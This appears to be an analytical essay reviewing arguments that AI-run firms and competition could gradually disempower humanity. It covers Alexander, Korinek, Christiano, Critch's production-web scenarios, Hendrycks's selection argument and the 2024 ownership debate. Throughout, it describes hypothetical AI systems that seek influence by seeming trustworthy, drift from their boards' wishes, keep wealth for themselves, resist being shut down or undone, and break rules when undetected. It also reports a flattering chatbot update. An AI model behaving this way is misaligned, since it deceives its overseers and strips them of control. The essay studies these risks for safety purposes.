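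Alexander thought that automating the investor was less far-fetched than it sounded. The DAO, an investment fund run by software on the Ethereum network, already allocated money by its members' votes, and other groups were trying to pick investments by machine learning. Somebody might combine the two. Such a fund would have an advantage even if it invested no better than Wall Street, because it would not have to make its managers rich. (Whether the law would let a fund or company own itself is a separate problem.)

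He then raised the obvious objection that people are still the final customers and investors. One way around it would be a closed loop, in which one company buys steel to make mining robots and another buys mining robots to produce steel. The two could trade with each other and expand for ever, even if nobody else wanted either product. Andrew Critch later used the term "production web" for a much larger network of automated companies that no longer need people.

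Alexander did not think anyone would build such a loop on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, and the next ones sold to companies that sold to people, so all demand should lead back to a human customer. Ownership should lead back to people too. A company may belong to a fund that belongs to another fund, but somebody put in the first money, which makes people the "stockholders of last resort". A rich eccentric could finance a closed loop but would have little reason to.

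He answered his own objection by arguing that errors could build up. Suppose a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from the nearest human customer, and each layer's goal differs slightly from what the next one needs. The mine could end up doing something no person wants. He gave a real example from finance, where people were considering spending millions on floating platforms halfway between New York and London to trade a fraction of a second sooner.

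By a rough calculation, if each layer passes on 99.9% of what people want, about 90% survives a hundred layers. At 99% only 37% survives, and at 95% less than 1%. This assumes that nothing corrects the errors along the way, but markets usually do. A mining company that digs up the wrong ore loses its customers, however many layers separate it from the public. Errors could grow only where a company did not depend on the buyers further down the chain, for instance because it had large reserves or its lenders were making the same mistake. The steel and robot companies would also need land and electricity, and would have to offer their owners something in return.

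A different objection, from a reader called Graeme, was that even if AI made almost everyone's work obsolete, a few million extremely rich people would still be buying things, and the economy could not move faster than people chose to put AI in charge. This is a good reason to expect the change to be slow at first. It is a weaker reason to expect it to stay slow, since an owner who has handed over control may not be able to take it back.

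Alexander expected problems even if people remained the customers and shareholders. Companies already look for loopholes in the rules that limit their profits. A fully automated company would have only the scruples that somebody had managed to program into it, so the political problem of regulating companies would become the unsolved technical problem of alignment. He also worried that no government could shut one down. If a state banned Uber, a programmer could release a similar service that took payment in bitcoin and rewarded anyone who supplied it with computing power.

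The DAO soon tested that last claim. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and took about a third of its money. Most of Ethereum's users then adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the funds. The DAO was a simple program and its users were angry, so the case is weak evidence about a competent automated company with satisfied customers. It does show that people can sometimes overrule software that nobody formally controls, if enough of them agree.

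By the mid-2020s, the idea of a fully automated company had become much more respectable. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that the last of OpenAI's five stages of AI development is a system that can function as an entire organisation. *Intelligence Curse*, an essay about AI and the economy, predicts that automation will move through existing organisations from bottom to top. The battery company loses its people in roughly this order, except that its inventor goes before its workers.

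Near the end of his essay, Alexander wrote, "I don't think the future will be like this." He expected an AI to become superintelligent in the laboratory, before anyone could build an economy around it. His scenario required advanced AI, fast economic growth and no intelligence explosion in the near term, and he thought the last condition was the least likely. That condition had held as of late 2026, though an explosion could still happen. Companies had been selling increasingly capable AI systems for several years, and businesses had been adopting them gradually.

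### Korinek's artificially intelligent agents

Alexander allowed that the economy might contain a few artificial entities with preferences of their own, such as an automated charity that paid for mathematical research. The economist Anton Korinek gave all machines a similar status. Economists normally treat people as agents, who work and consume, and machines as objects in which people invest. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents*, described both as entities that absorb spending, supply labour or some other input, and multiply at a rate that depends on what they absorb:

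N(t + 1) = G(x) × N(t)

Here N is the number of entities of one type, x is the amount each absorbs, and G is the resulting growth. The equation has the same form for people, who absorb food, and for machines, which absorb electricity. It also does not require machines to want anything, because, as Korinek pointed out in *Humans, AIAs, and the Return of Malthus*, one can describe an entity's behaviour equally well as maximising its satisfaction or its growth.

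People and machines share the economy's output, and producing it also requires something in fixed supply, such as land or energy. As machines multiply, their demand raises the price of that resource. If a machine costs less to maintain than a person needs to survive, machines can keep multiplying after human wages have fallen below subsistence. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from the Darden School of Business, Korinek wrote that this could end in an economy "of the machines, by the machines and for the machines".

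The outcome for people depends mainly on who owns the fixed resource. Owners of land and power stations would collect rising rents and could live very well as long as the law protected their title. People who relied on their work for income would be in danger much sooner.

Korinek also argued that such agents already existed, and named Google and Facebook as the most tangible examples. Their algorithms and data let them do things no human could, and they were accumulating wealth. Technology companies had spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018. By his estimate, the machine side of the economy had grown at double-digit rates for a decade, while the human side had barely grown.

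Spending on data centres has since risen to many times the 2018 figure, which fits his claim that machines would absorb more and more resources. The increase is weaker evidence that the machines are agents in their own right, because human executives approved the spending, expecting customers to pay for the results. As long as this remains the case, an economist can still describe the spending as people investing in equipment.

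*How to Count AIs* starts from the same comparison between computing power and food but concludes, more hopefully, that whoever controls an AI agent's resources has leverage over what it does. Korinek's machines would escape that leverage only if they could earn or own the resources they needed.

### Christiano on what failure looks like

None of these writers explained in much detail why people who still owned the machines would not notice they were losing control. Christiano offered an explanation in *What failure looks like* (2019). He began with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A campaign can test a thousand messages to find the one that best persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot use trial and error in the same way to help him decide whether she would make the country better. Likewise, police can reduce the number of reported crimes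 without reducing crime, and a person's wealth on paper can grow while her control over resources shrinks.

Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen this gap. Companies pursuing profit would eventually find that the best ways to increase it were to manipulate customers and capture regulators. Investors would "own" shares in more and more profitable companies, but when they tried to use their money to change the world, their advisers would manipulate them into believing they had succeeded. These investors would not realise that, like small savers in an index fund, they had cash-flow rights without control rights.

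People would correct the early failures by choosing better measures. But as the economy became more complicated, choosing good measures would become too hard for people, and they would hand that task to systems that also pursued measurable goals. Any country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Educated people would disagree about whether anything was wrong, because most of them really would be getting richer.

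ChatGPT provided a small example in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made the chatbot excessively flattering. This was partly the result of training that gave weight to users' thumbs-up ratings, which rewarded what pleased users at that moment and not always what helped them. The failure was obvious and the company reversed it quickly, as Christiano would expect at an early stage. His pessimism depends on the assumption that AI will be much less useful for detecting such failures than for causing them. An AI system that could reliably explain to shareholders what their company was doing would weaken his argument considerably.

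The second half of the essay is about AI systems that seek influence. Developers train an AI system by trying many variations and keeping those that perform well. A system that sought influence for its own sake would have reason to perform well, since people would then use it more widely. Training could therefore favour it just as much as a system that pursued the goals its developers intended. Christiano did not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. He thought it very plausible that this would happen by default and possible, though less likely, that it would happen almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

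Once such systems were common, they would be difficult to remove. If people gave more responsibility to systems that seemed trustworthy, the best way for a system to gain influence would be to seem trustworthy. The systems would be useful and well behaved as long as people could replace them. Then a shock, such as a war or a large cyberattack, might cause several to fail at once, and the rest would no longer have any reason to cooperate. People could also lose control without violence, if an automated army one day ignored a general's order.

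No failure on that scale has occurred. This is less reassuring than it would be for most predictions, because Christiano expected influence-seeking systems to behave well until people could no longer recover. He also thought that preventing small failures might leave people without any larger warning. His argument is therefore hard to test by watching the economy. Methods that reveal what a trained system is trying to do would provide better evidence.

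In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano described how delegation could become irreversible. He imagined people handing their work to 100 billion AI "employees" and then having no other way to get it done. Almost everyone doing anything in the world would be an AI system, he said, and these systems would not want to go back and would be strong enough to stop people from undoing the change.

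## The production web and the dispute it started, 2021 to 2023

Christiano's *What failure looks like* traced the loss of control to AI systems that pursued the wrong goals. In March 2021 Critch, an AI researcher and former algorithmic stock trader, put more of the blame on competition. His post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which humanity dies out without any single person, company or AI system being the cause.

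### How the production web grows

In the first story, researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and competing technology companies use it to build a "management assistant". The assistant studies a company's cash flows, workflows and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff and even settle conflicts, so they let it.

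The software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, sometimes including the chief executive. Companies that keep people in charge fall behind. The most automated companies negotiate faster and handle more deals, and they increasingly trade with each other. Eventually they include suppliers of materials, land, buildings and power, along with manufacturers whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form the production web, a network that can operate without any input from outside companies. One member then develops software that can do engineering, including upgrades to the management assistant. Within a few years most of the companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with very generous retirement packages.

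Alexander had doubted that anyone would build a closed loop of companies on purpose. In Critch's story, the loop forms without anyone planning it, as each automated company looks for suppliers that can keep up with it.

Up to this point almost everyone gains, since goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and government auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can no longer tell whether their companies are serving people or only keeping them content. Courts cannot easily intervene, because under antitrust policy they judge companies largely by what they do for consumers.

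Eventually everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then their factories are well defended and supply people's basic needs, so nobody can shut them down. The companies no longer need human goodwill, and less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, all of which machines can do without. People are therefore relatively disempowered but live well for a long time before they lose what they need to survive.

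### Four versions of the story

Critch told the story four times and changed who does what.

| Version | What AI automates first | What happens to banks and governments | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Management | Companies bypass the banks, and auditors lose their records | Years |
| 1b | Engineering | As in 1a | Years |
| 1c | Management | Banks automate, and countries compete by loosening their rules | Years |
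| 1d | Deal-making between companies | Officials notice too late to organise any opposition | Self-copying factories by the start of year two |

In version 1b, engineers hand their projects to a coding assistant, and some companies use it to build software that negotiates for them. Automated management comes later, and the ending is the same.

In version 1c, regulators keep their records and demand regular reports on how the companies and their banks spend money and how this will benefit society. But some countries ask for less, attract the companies, and see their exports boom. Stricter countries then relax their rules or lose importance. When citizens ask for a return to a human-centred economy, governments find that they would have to fight a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. This version is more convincing than 1a because the regulators understand quite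 well what is going on. They fail because countries cannot agree on common rules.

Version 1d replaces companies with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run on software, as the Ethereum investment fund did. A fictional company called CoinMart wants people to use its new currency, so it releases free software that finds profitable deals between businesses, arranges them by email and takes a cut. There are five DAOs after a month and dozens after two. Within five months they have arrangements with almost every major company. Some of them run anonymous news sites, which leak true information that makes companies more willing to make deals.

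One DAO grows rich on the stock market, buys control of large property companies and builds free solar-powered homes, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. House prices fall, so homeowners receive free cars and yachts to discourage them from calling for regulation. Early in the second year, three DAOs start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories.

Each of these factories builds five more a day. With unlimited materials, one factory would become more than two billion in 12 days. Real factories would run short of ore, electricity and computer chips long before that, so 1d is a poor guide to timing. Its politics are more believable, because few governments would find it easy to close an organisation that was giving their voters houses.

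### A process that continues whoever carries it out

Critch calls the common element in these stories a robust agent-agnostic process, a process that tends to continue whichever actor carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one member wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Changing the whole group's mind may be an easier way to keep one member from the restaurant than changing hers alone.

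In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce, which works as a control loop, rather like a thermostat. When a company or country slows down, it loses business to others that don't, so automation continues overall. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the concept, explained that it is a way to focus on the structure of a market, such as whether there are monopolies or unions and whether the industry is likely to capture its regulator. In his view, market structure explains the outcome better than the choices of particular firms.

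Another of Critch's examples is a war that starts by accident. Two countries each build a system to detect attacks. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically. In the other, officers watch the screens but have public orders to retaliate whenever the system reports an attack. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. The officers make no difference because their orders commit them to do what the automatic system would have done. Similarly, a company director's veto makes little or no difference if the director always approves the software's recommendation.

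Critch therefore concludes that aligning single systems is not enough. If one company sacrificed some speed to make its AI safer, or a government shut down one reckless company, a competitor would take the same step instead. He still thinks work on individual systems is valuable and arguably necessary, but he also wants researchers to find ways to reduce competitive pressure and help companies and countries cooperate. A process of this kind could also protect people, and he endorses one proposed by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a market in regulation where competition to find good solutions would help regulators keep up with technology.

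All four versions end the same way, but Critch wrote the endings, so this is not evidence that the process is robust. History would be a better test, and the historical record is mixed. Critch cites policy research which found that competition on safety has sometimes produced a race to the top or the middle, and probably works differently in different industries. The territorial states that displaced the Hanseatic League competed partly by offering merchants better law.

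### Would an aligned firm betray its shareholders?

In the comments on the post, Christiano asked at what point a firm aligned with its shareholders would act against them. Such a firm would also automate fully, trade with the rest of the web and invest as efficiently as its rivals. Competition explains why it would produce and save so much, but not why its owners would never receive the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, an AI chief executive that served the owners would work as hard to secure them as it did to build factories. Long before then, it could also tell the board what was going wrong.

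Critch replied by describing how those meetings might stop. At first the board meets regularly to correct the AI chief executive's course. Then it notices that the meetings slow the company down, and tells the AI to act without them. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Alignment declines in small steps, with the directors approving each one. Every board would like the others to stop giving up oversight, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and antitrust law may even hinder one.

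He also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks. An AI system that serves its owners almost perfectly may still drift away from their interests over the course of a million decisions, much as small errors could build up along Alexander's chain of companies.

Christiano disagreed. He answered that an AI system is clearly misaligned if it keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the directors really want, or if it takes people's property and does not return it when they ask. He thought the story was dangerous exactly to the extent that its AI systems were misaligned, and that the obvious remedy was to align them.

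Much of this dispute is about what AI systems do when nobody is checking. Christiano's argument depends on an AI chief executive staying responsive, so that a board could ignore it for a year, then ask for a dividend and get one. Critch's argument depends on three conditions: alignment wears away without regular checks, the checks are slow enough that a company loses business by doing them, and boards cannot agree to keep them.

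Christiano has the stronger argument about the story as written. The companies in it pursue "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from the early days of the management software, and Critch accepted that these companies were misaligned. But Critch is probably right about what companies will buy. He expects them to use AI once it is reliable enough to give them a competitive advantage, which is a much lower standard than being safe for everyone. Christiano largely agreed. He thought many customers would be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that performed well in audits and kept the board content, so commercial incentives might not produce enough alignment.

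Another participant pointed out that a company can raise its share price in ways that harm its shareholders, such as polluting the town where they live or ruining another company whose shares they also hold. Both already happen under human managers. These examples partly answer Christiano's first question, but they fall well short of explaining why shareholders would lose everything.

Carl Shulman, another participant, doubted that governments would stand by. He argued that a few large powers control a large share of the world's output and an even larger share of its AI industry, and that they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than the prospect of human extinction. Honest AI advisers would warn them in time. Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment of each system with its user would remove most of the risk, though he allowed that the balance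 could change if AI let small firms or countries match the great powers.

Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race between two or more cultures would end in extinction this century, compared with at most about 3% for a takeover by a single power. He gave no calculation for either number. Shulman's point is a strong reason to doubt extinction, which no government wants, but a weaker reason to doubt a gradual loss of influence, because a government could notice the loss and still prefer the economic growth.

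### What investors add to the process

Near the end of the exchange, Critch described how investors could strengthen companies that later displace them. He imagined two cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares only about efficiency and growth appears in one culture, and its automated companies do very well. People in the other culture also want influence over the future, and the easiest way to get it is to invest in such companies or copy them. The companies multiply, cooperate easily because they share a simple goal, and eventually overwhelm both cultures.

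Christiano asked why people who want only power should beat people who want human flourishing but save to have influence later. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of her income, in a world where the average is 99%, would lose about half her share of world wealth while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction of income saved, the loss is smaller, about 31%. Bostrom made the same comparison between agents who reinvest everything and agents who spend something on enjoyment.

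Whether people keep their share of wealth depends heavily on their saving almost everything they earn. Christiano put the current world savings rate at only 25%. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, someone saving at that rate would become about ten times richer, but her share of total wealth would fall to a thousandth of what it had been, leaving her with almost no economic influence. To prevent this, ordinary savers would need to change their habits completely, or governments would need to tax the owners whose wealth grows fastest. Christiano noted that taxes already move far more wealth from high savers to low savers than his example requires.

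He also asked for a concrete example of growth-seeking companies cooperating better than the countries they came from. An American manufacturer that gave its trade secrets to a Chinese competitor would lose business, so selection should work against such generosity. Critch suggested that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. This answer is weak because two firms whose owners cared about human welfare could make the same agreement. Critch needed to show why a simple goal makes bargaining so much easier, but the exchange ended before he did.

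Another question was why well-aligned AI systems would not arrange the cooperation themselves. Dozens of AI chief executives could each see where the race was leading and propose a common limit to their boards. Critch answered that being aligned with its own company does not by itself make an AI system good at bargaining with others. That is true, but AI systems skilled enough to run an economy would presumably also be skilled negotiators. The harder obstacles would be human, such as boards that refused to sign or laws that forbade them to.

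### Slow incumbents and the aims of AI systems

A later review of Critch's post praised it highly but questioned its assumption that much of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. Large companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may turn against firms that dismiss their staff. The reviewer thought more detailed scenarios could probably deal with these problems.

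Large, persistent productivity gaps between factories in the same industry support the objection. A bank with loyal customers could keep human managers long after they had stopped being the cheapest choice. This would slow the production web but might not change its direction. The delay could still matter a great deal, because it would give governments more time to act while the companies still needed human customers. Once the web could supply itself, a boycott would have little effect.

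Another reader replied to the review that most of the danger still comes from AI systems' own goals, and that the post distracts people from this. That criticism applies better to the extinction ending, which requires misalignment because the AI systems must let people die, than to a gradual loss of influence. Competition could cause the gradual loss even if every AI system were loyal to its own company.

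The writer of a newsletter on alignment research suggested that the story combines a failure of alignment with a failure of coordination, and would no longer be very plausible if either became much less severe. Critch agreed. On that reading, he and Christiano differed mainly about where additional researchers would do the most good.

### Hendrycks on natural selection

Critch described competitive pressure in general terms. Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tried to derive its effects from evolutionary theory. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, natural selection occurs in any population that meets three conditions, none of which requires genes. Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet all three.

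**Variation** means that members of the population differ. Companies, armies and households will want different AI systems and give them different goals. For example, some companies will tell their systems never to break the law, while less scrupulous ones will tell theirs to avoid getting caught.

**Retention** means that each generation resembles the last, which doesn't require exact copying. Developers build new systems by modifying old ones, imitating successful rivals and reusing data and designs.

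**Differential fitness** means that some variants spread faster than others. An AI system spreads when people adopt it, which they may do because it is useful or only seems useful. They may also keep a system because it has become so much a part of their daily operations that switching it off would be painful.

Web browsers meet the same conditions. Google Chrome spread because users preferred it to Internet Explorer, and Microsoft eventually built a browser on the same underlying technology.

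Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. He uses the word for behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, gives the example of AI systems that help people build successors that are more intelligent but happen to be harder to interpret. This reduces human control, although nobody wanted that.

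Hendrycks defines selfishness so broadly that an AI system counts as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people without jobs, even if it has no idea what a human being is. By that definition, a tractor was selfish towards the farm workers it replaced. Selection may well favour systems that are selfish in this sense, but it does not follow that they will deceive people or seek power, the traits that make his conclusion alarming. He argues for those traits separately, on the grounds that a system willing to break rules has more options than one that is not, and will do better whenever it can avoid detection. This argument holds only while detection is poor and the penalties are small.

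Hendrycks's account avoids one weakness of older arguments about AI takeover, which often imagined a single system pursuing a strange goal to the extreme, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He points out that such a system would do badly against rivals without such a goal. The AI systems he worries about are good at surviving in an ordinary competitive market.

He compares generations of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself to play several games in ways that were much harder to explain, and language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. Transparency has declined, but the trend is less uniform than he suggests, because a language model can follow instructions in plain English, a form of control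 that Deep Blue never offered.

### The Price equation

Hendrycks rests the three conditions on the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average value of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait and w is fitness, the number of copies a variant has in the next generation for each copy it has now. A bar and E both mean an average over the population. The first term measures selection and is positive if variants with more of the trait spread faster. The second measures how the variants themselves change as they pass to the next generation.

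Suppose that two AI products share a market equally. Firms that use the cautious product let it make 20% of their major decisions without human approval, and firms that use the bold one let it make 80%, so the average is 50%. Over a year, use of the bold product grows by half, while use of the cautious one stays level. Fitness here is the factor by which a product's use grows. Its average is 1.25, and its covariance with the share of decisions made without approval is 0.075, so selection raises the average share by 0.075 ÷ 1.25, or 6 percentage points. The table shows this result and what happens if developers or governments act.

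| What happens during the year | Average share of decisions without approval |
|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | 56% |
| Only the cautious product's developer cuts its share, from 20% to 10% | 52% |
| Both developers cut their product's share by 10 points | 46% |
| A law stops the bold product from growing | 50% |
| A law makes use of the bold product shrink by a fifth | 47% |

The case where only one developer acts illustrates Hendrycks's warning that a few responsible companies cannot solve the problem. Joint action works better, but it has to continue. If each developer cuts its product's share once and then stops, the average climbs back to 52% the following year, because the bold product is still spreading faster.

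The equation also exposes a gap in Hendrycks's argument. It is an accounting identity that holds for any population, so it cannot show that selection is strong. Hendrycks acknowledges that the strength of selection is the open question, which depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how varied they are and how fiercely their owners compete. His more exact statement of the conditions, which follows the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, also requires that variation be passed on without developmental bias, which roughly means that the second term must not work against the first. This is often a fair approximation in biology, because mutations are not directed towards a goal. But AI developers deliberately redesign their products with every release, so the second term could be large and could either reinforce or oppose the first.

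The most natural reply is that people choose which AI systems to copy, much as farmers choose which cattle to breed. Hendrycks answers that developers have less choice than they appear to, because a company mostly selects whatever keeps it competitive, so its decisions pass on market pressure rather than resist it. He adds that people may try to remove a harmful trait too late, after they already depend on the system. His answer is convincing for a single company in an unregulated market, but it does not apply to a government that can change the market for everyone.

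### Institutions that change which systems spread

Hendrycks's example of aviation shows what such a government can do. American airlines compete hard, yet commercial aviation deaths in the United States fell by 95% over two decades. The Federal Aviation Administration must approve the design of a new aircraft before it enters service, so a manufacturer gains little by designing a cheaper but more dangerous one. In the equation's terms, the regulator lowers the fitness of unsafe designs. Hendrycks wants similar rules for AI, along with international cooperation to reduce competition and a delay of several decades before anyone grants AI systems rights. He also warns that aviation rules developed in response to fatal crashes, and that AI would need its rules before a disaster happened.

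*From Firms to Computation* (Harre, 2025) builds institutions into the theory. It combines the study of how selection acts on organisations at several levels at once with the economist Masahiko Aoki's view of firms as computational processes. It also draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's principles for lasting institutions, which she developed from communities that managed shared resources such as fisheries. In this account, rules like Ostrom's evolve alongside organisations and help to keep AI aligned with people. Harre uses a multilevel version of the Price equation to include both selection and governance in one calculation.

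Adding a second level considerably changes the example of the two products. Suppose two countries of equal size start with the same mixture of products, and only one passes the law that stops the bold product from growing. The average share of decisions made without approval stays at 50% in the country with the law and rises to 56% in the other. AI use in the country without the law also grows by a quarter, which gives it more weight in the world average, and that average rises to about 53%. The law has prevented almost half of the increase, but it has also cut the country's share of world AI use from 50% to 44% in a single year. This loss of share is the pressure that makes strict countries give way in version 1c of the production web.

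That result assumes the bold product brings only growth. If it also caused expensive failures, or if customers and investors preferred a country where they could trust the firms, the stricter country might grow faster and others would have reason to copy its law. Harre's framework can represent either case, but which is closer to the truth depends on how much a firm loses by requiring human approval.

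## The 2024 debate on keeping power through ownership

A country that insists on human approval of AI decisions may lose ground to one that does not. In 2024, some writers on AI debated whether people as a class can keep their share of wealth and power by owning AI-directed organisations that no longer need their work. Some concluded that humanity should stop defending its own institutions and buy a stake in whatever was going to replace them. Others replied that the stake would shrink or give its owners very little say.

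### The case for yielding early

Advocates of yielding early start from the founder's dilemma, which many people face after starting a company. A founder can keep control of a small business and risk losing to better-funded rivals, or she can sell shares to investors and own a smaller part of a much larger business, which may develop in ways she dislikes.

Humanity's position is supposed to be similar. If people insist on running governments, courts and banks themselves, these institutions may become so inefficient that they survive only by suppressing newcomers. People who give up control while they still own nearly everything can negotiate good terms. If they hold on too long, they may lose both control and wealth.

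The argument assumes a "market singularity", in which AI improves quickly but no single system or company gets far ahead of the rest, because each must keep buying goods and services from others. Interest rates would indicate how fast the transition was happening. If real rates never went above 50% a year, it might take decades. Organisations in this scenario gain power mainly by accumulating capital, so people who own capital have something to bargain with.

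How much wealth human owners keep depends on alignment. An AI system that serves its owner perfectly is capital, like a lorry, because everything it earns goes to the owner. A less aligned system keeps some of its earnings, perhaps through a deal with its owner, and can invest them for its own purposes long after anyone wants its services. Advocates of yielding early would rather tolerate this than try to prevent it, because they think an AI system that can earn money legally has less reason to rebel. They accept that the AI share of wealth will only rise.

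They expect competition to keep the rise slow. Copying software is cheap, so AI systems that offer the same service should drive each other's pay down towards the cost of running them, though patents, trade secrets and monopolies would weaken this effect. Efficient financial markets would also help. When well-informed investors can bet against an overpriced share, they correct its price for everybody, so a person who buys a bit of everything earns nearly as much as an expert. This partly answers Bostrom's worry that machine investors would earn higher returns than human ones.

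The optimistic forum post *Malthusian Competition (not as bad as it seems)* finds no meaningful difference between an AI system that a person owns and an identical one that nobody owns but that has to compete with its peers to sell services to people who own all the capital. This is roughly correct under perfect competition, because the independent system earns just enough to keep running and can save nothing. But few real markets are that competitive, and an independent system with even a small profit could reinvest it for as long as it ran.

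Advocates of yielding early also want to make political influence tradeable. People can't sell a seat on a council that is losing importance the way they can sell shares in a declining company, so these advocates expect people to find repeatedly that they have lost influence over the institutions that matter while keeping firm control of those that don't. They propose a market in dividend-paying shares of political bodies and wider use of prediction markets in government. People who needed a particular law would pay lobbyists to obtain it.

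This is the least convincing part of the case. Votes protect people without money because nobody can buy them all. In a market for influence, the rich would probably accumulate votes, and AI systems with their own wealth could bid too. A law that people have to keep paying for lasts only as long as they can outbid everyone who wants to repeal it, which becomes harder every year if the AI share of wealth keeps rising.

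A further safeguard is to spread wealth across several jurisdictions, meaning any systems that can record and protect ownership, including countries and blockchains. Christiano had warned that many automated systems might fail at once. If the world's legal systems were closely linked, such a failure could wipe out all human property. If they were separate, owners could move their money out of one that looked likely to fail, and people could use markets to bet on which would fail next. This would work better for money than for land or data centres, which stay where they are and depend on the local police.

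### How leakage reduces the human share

A short model connects alignment to ownership. Let total wealth *W* grow at a constant rate *r*. Human wealth *H* grows at the lower rate r(1 − a), because a fraction *a* of its growth, the leakage rate, goes to AI systems. If people own everything at the start, their share after time *t* is

H(t) / W(t) = e^(r(1 − a)t) / e^(rt) = e^(−art)

Now let *M* be the factor by which total wealth multiplies over the whole period. Since M = e^(rt), the human share at the end is

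M^(−a)

The growth rate has dropped out. A thousandfold expansion costs people the same share whether it takes 20 years or 200.

| Leakage rate *a* | Human share if total wealth grows 1,000-fold | Human share if it grows 1,000,000-fold | Growth of human wealth in the 1,000-fold case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 93% | 87% | 933-fold |
| 0.1 | 50% | 25% | 501-fold |
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% | 32-fold |

People become much richer in every row, including those in which they lose nearly all of their relative position.

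The model leaves out spending, on the grounds that the rich already consume little of their income and that the biggest savers will come to own most of the wealth. But spending can greatly reduce people's final share. Suppose the leakage rate is 0.1, AI systems reinvest everything they get, and a dollar left to grow becomes $1,000. If people also reinvest everything, they end up with 50% of all wealth, as in the table. If they spend a tenth of their returns, they end up with 41%, and if they spend half, with 11%. At a savings rate of 25%, Christiano's figure for the whole world, they would end up with less than 4%.

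### Five reasons to doubt that owners would keep up

Beren Millidge, who blogs as Beren, set out the opposing case in May 2024. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* starts from the decline of the landed aristocracy and gives five reasons why human owners might also lose power.

**The most profitable kinds of capital change over time.** Industrialisation made factories and railways more profitable than farmland. AI could do the same for computing power, AI systems, or things that nobody has yet thought of owning. Owning most of the capital today does not guarantee owning most of it in the future, and may even be a handicap if today's capital is expensive to sell.

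**Investors who cannot predict which companies will succeed cannot buy a share of them all.** Index funds track established companies, but most of the growth in an economic revolution goes to new ones. Even professional investors cannot buy into every start-up in Silicon Valley. Some of the best start-ups need so little money that they fund their growth from their own profits, leaving outsiders with a small stake or none.

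The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel provide some evidence for this in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). They report that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They attribute the rise mainly to the growing importance of assets such as secret technology, which small investors have no good way to value. Ordinary savers still get some exposure to private firms because listed companies invest in them, as Microsoft did in OpenAI.

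**Owners would not capture all the value.** Suppose people owned all the capital and AI-run firms had to rent it from them. To keep the entire gain, the owners would need to charge each firm the most it could pay. Medieval landlords could nearly do this to their tenants because everyone knew roughly what a field would yield. A landlord renting a site to an industrialist did not know what the factory would earn, so he charged the going rate and the industrialist kept the rest. AI-run firms would presumably understand their own prospects far better than their human landlords and lenders would.

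**Growth dilutes the original owners' share.** Even a leak of 1% lets newcomers build up capital, which then grows alongside everyone else's. The original owners' share of the total shrinks with each economic generation, and faster growth makes the generations shorter.

Beren thinks that ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses and rarely lets them direct a business. Managers know their company well and think about it every day, while an investor may own shares in hundreds of companies. Beren expects investors to have even less control when the managers are AI systems that think faster than any shareholder.

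Most of the history behind these reasons concerns money passing between people, as when industrialists overtook landowners. An investor who fails to buy the next great AI company loses out to the people who did buy it, but humanity's total share stays the same. It also stays the same when a firm pays too little to rent its equipment, if people own the firm and receive its profits. The human share falls only when AI systems keep wealth for themselves, whether legally or in practice.

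Beren's argument therefore depends on there being independent AI agents. Beren admits that businesses have little direct reason to create them when obedient systems are more useful, but expects them to arise anyway, through mistakes, malice or companies gradually allowing AI more autonomy. That is plausible, but it makes the leakage rate much harder to guess from what happened to the aristocracy.

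### Testing the dilution claim

According to Beren, it is "essentially mathematically impossible" for the original owners to keep power unless they capture all the new value. This is true only in the very long run. An owner who loses 1% of her share in each round takes 69 rounds to lose half of it, while one who loses 50% in each round has less than 0.1% of her original share after ten. Beren suspects that incumbents in past revolutions kept less than half of the new value, which would put the losses nearer to the 50% rate.

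Counting in rounds also assumes a length for an economic generation, which nobody knows. The formula for the human share does not need this assumption. Setting M^(−a) equal to one half shows that people lose half their share after total wealth has doubled 1/a times, however long that takes.

| Leakage rate *a* | Doublings of total wealth before the human share halves | Time if wealth grows 3% a year | Time if it doubles every 18 months |
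|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | About 2,300 years | 150 years |
| 0.1 | 10 | About 230 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | About 47 years | 3 years |

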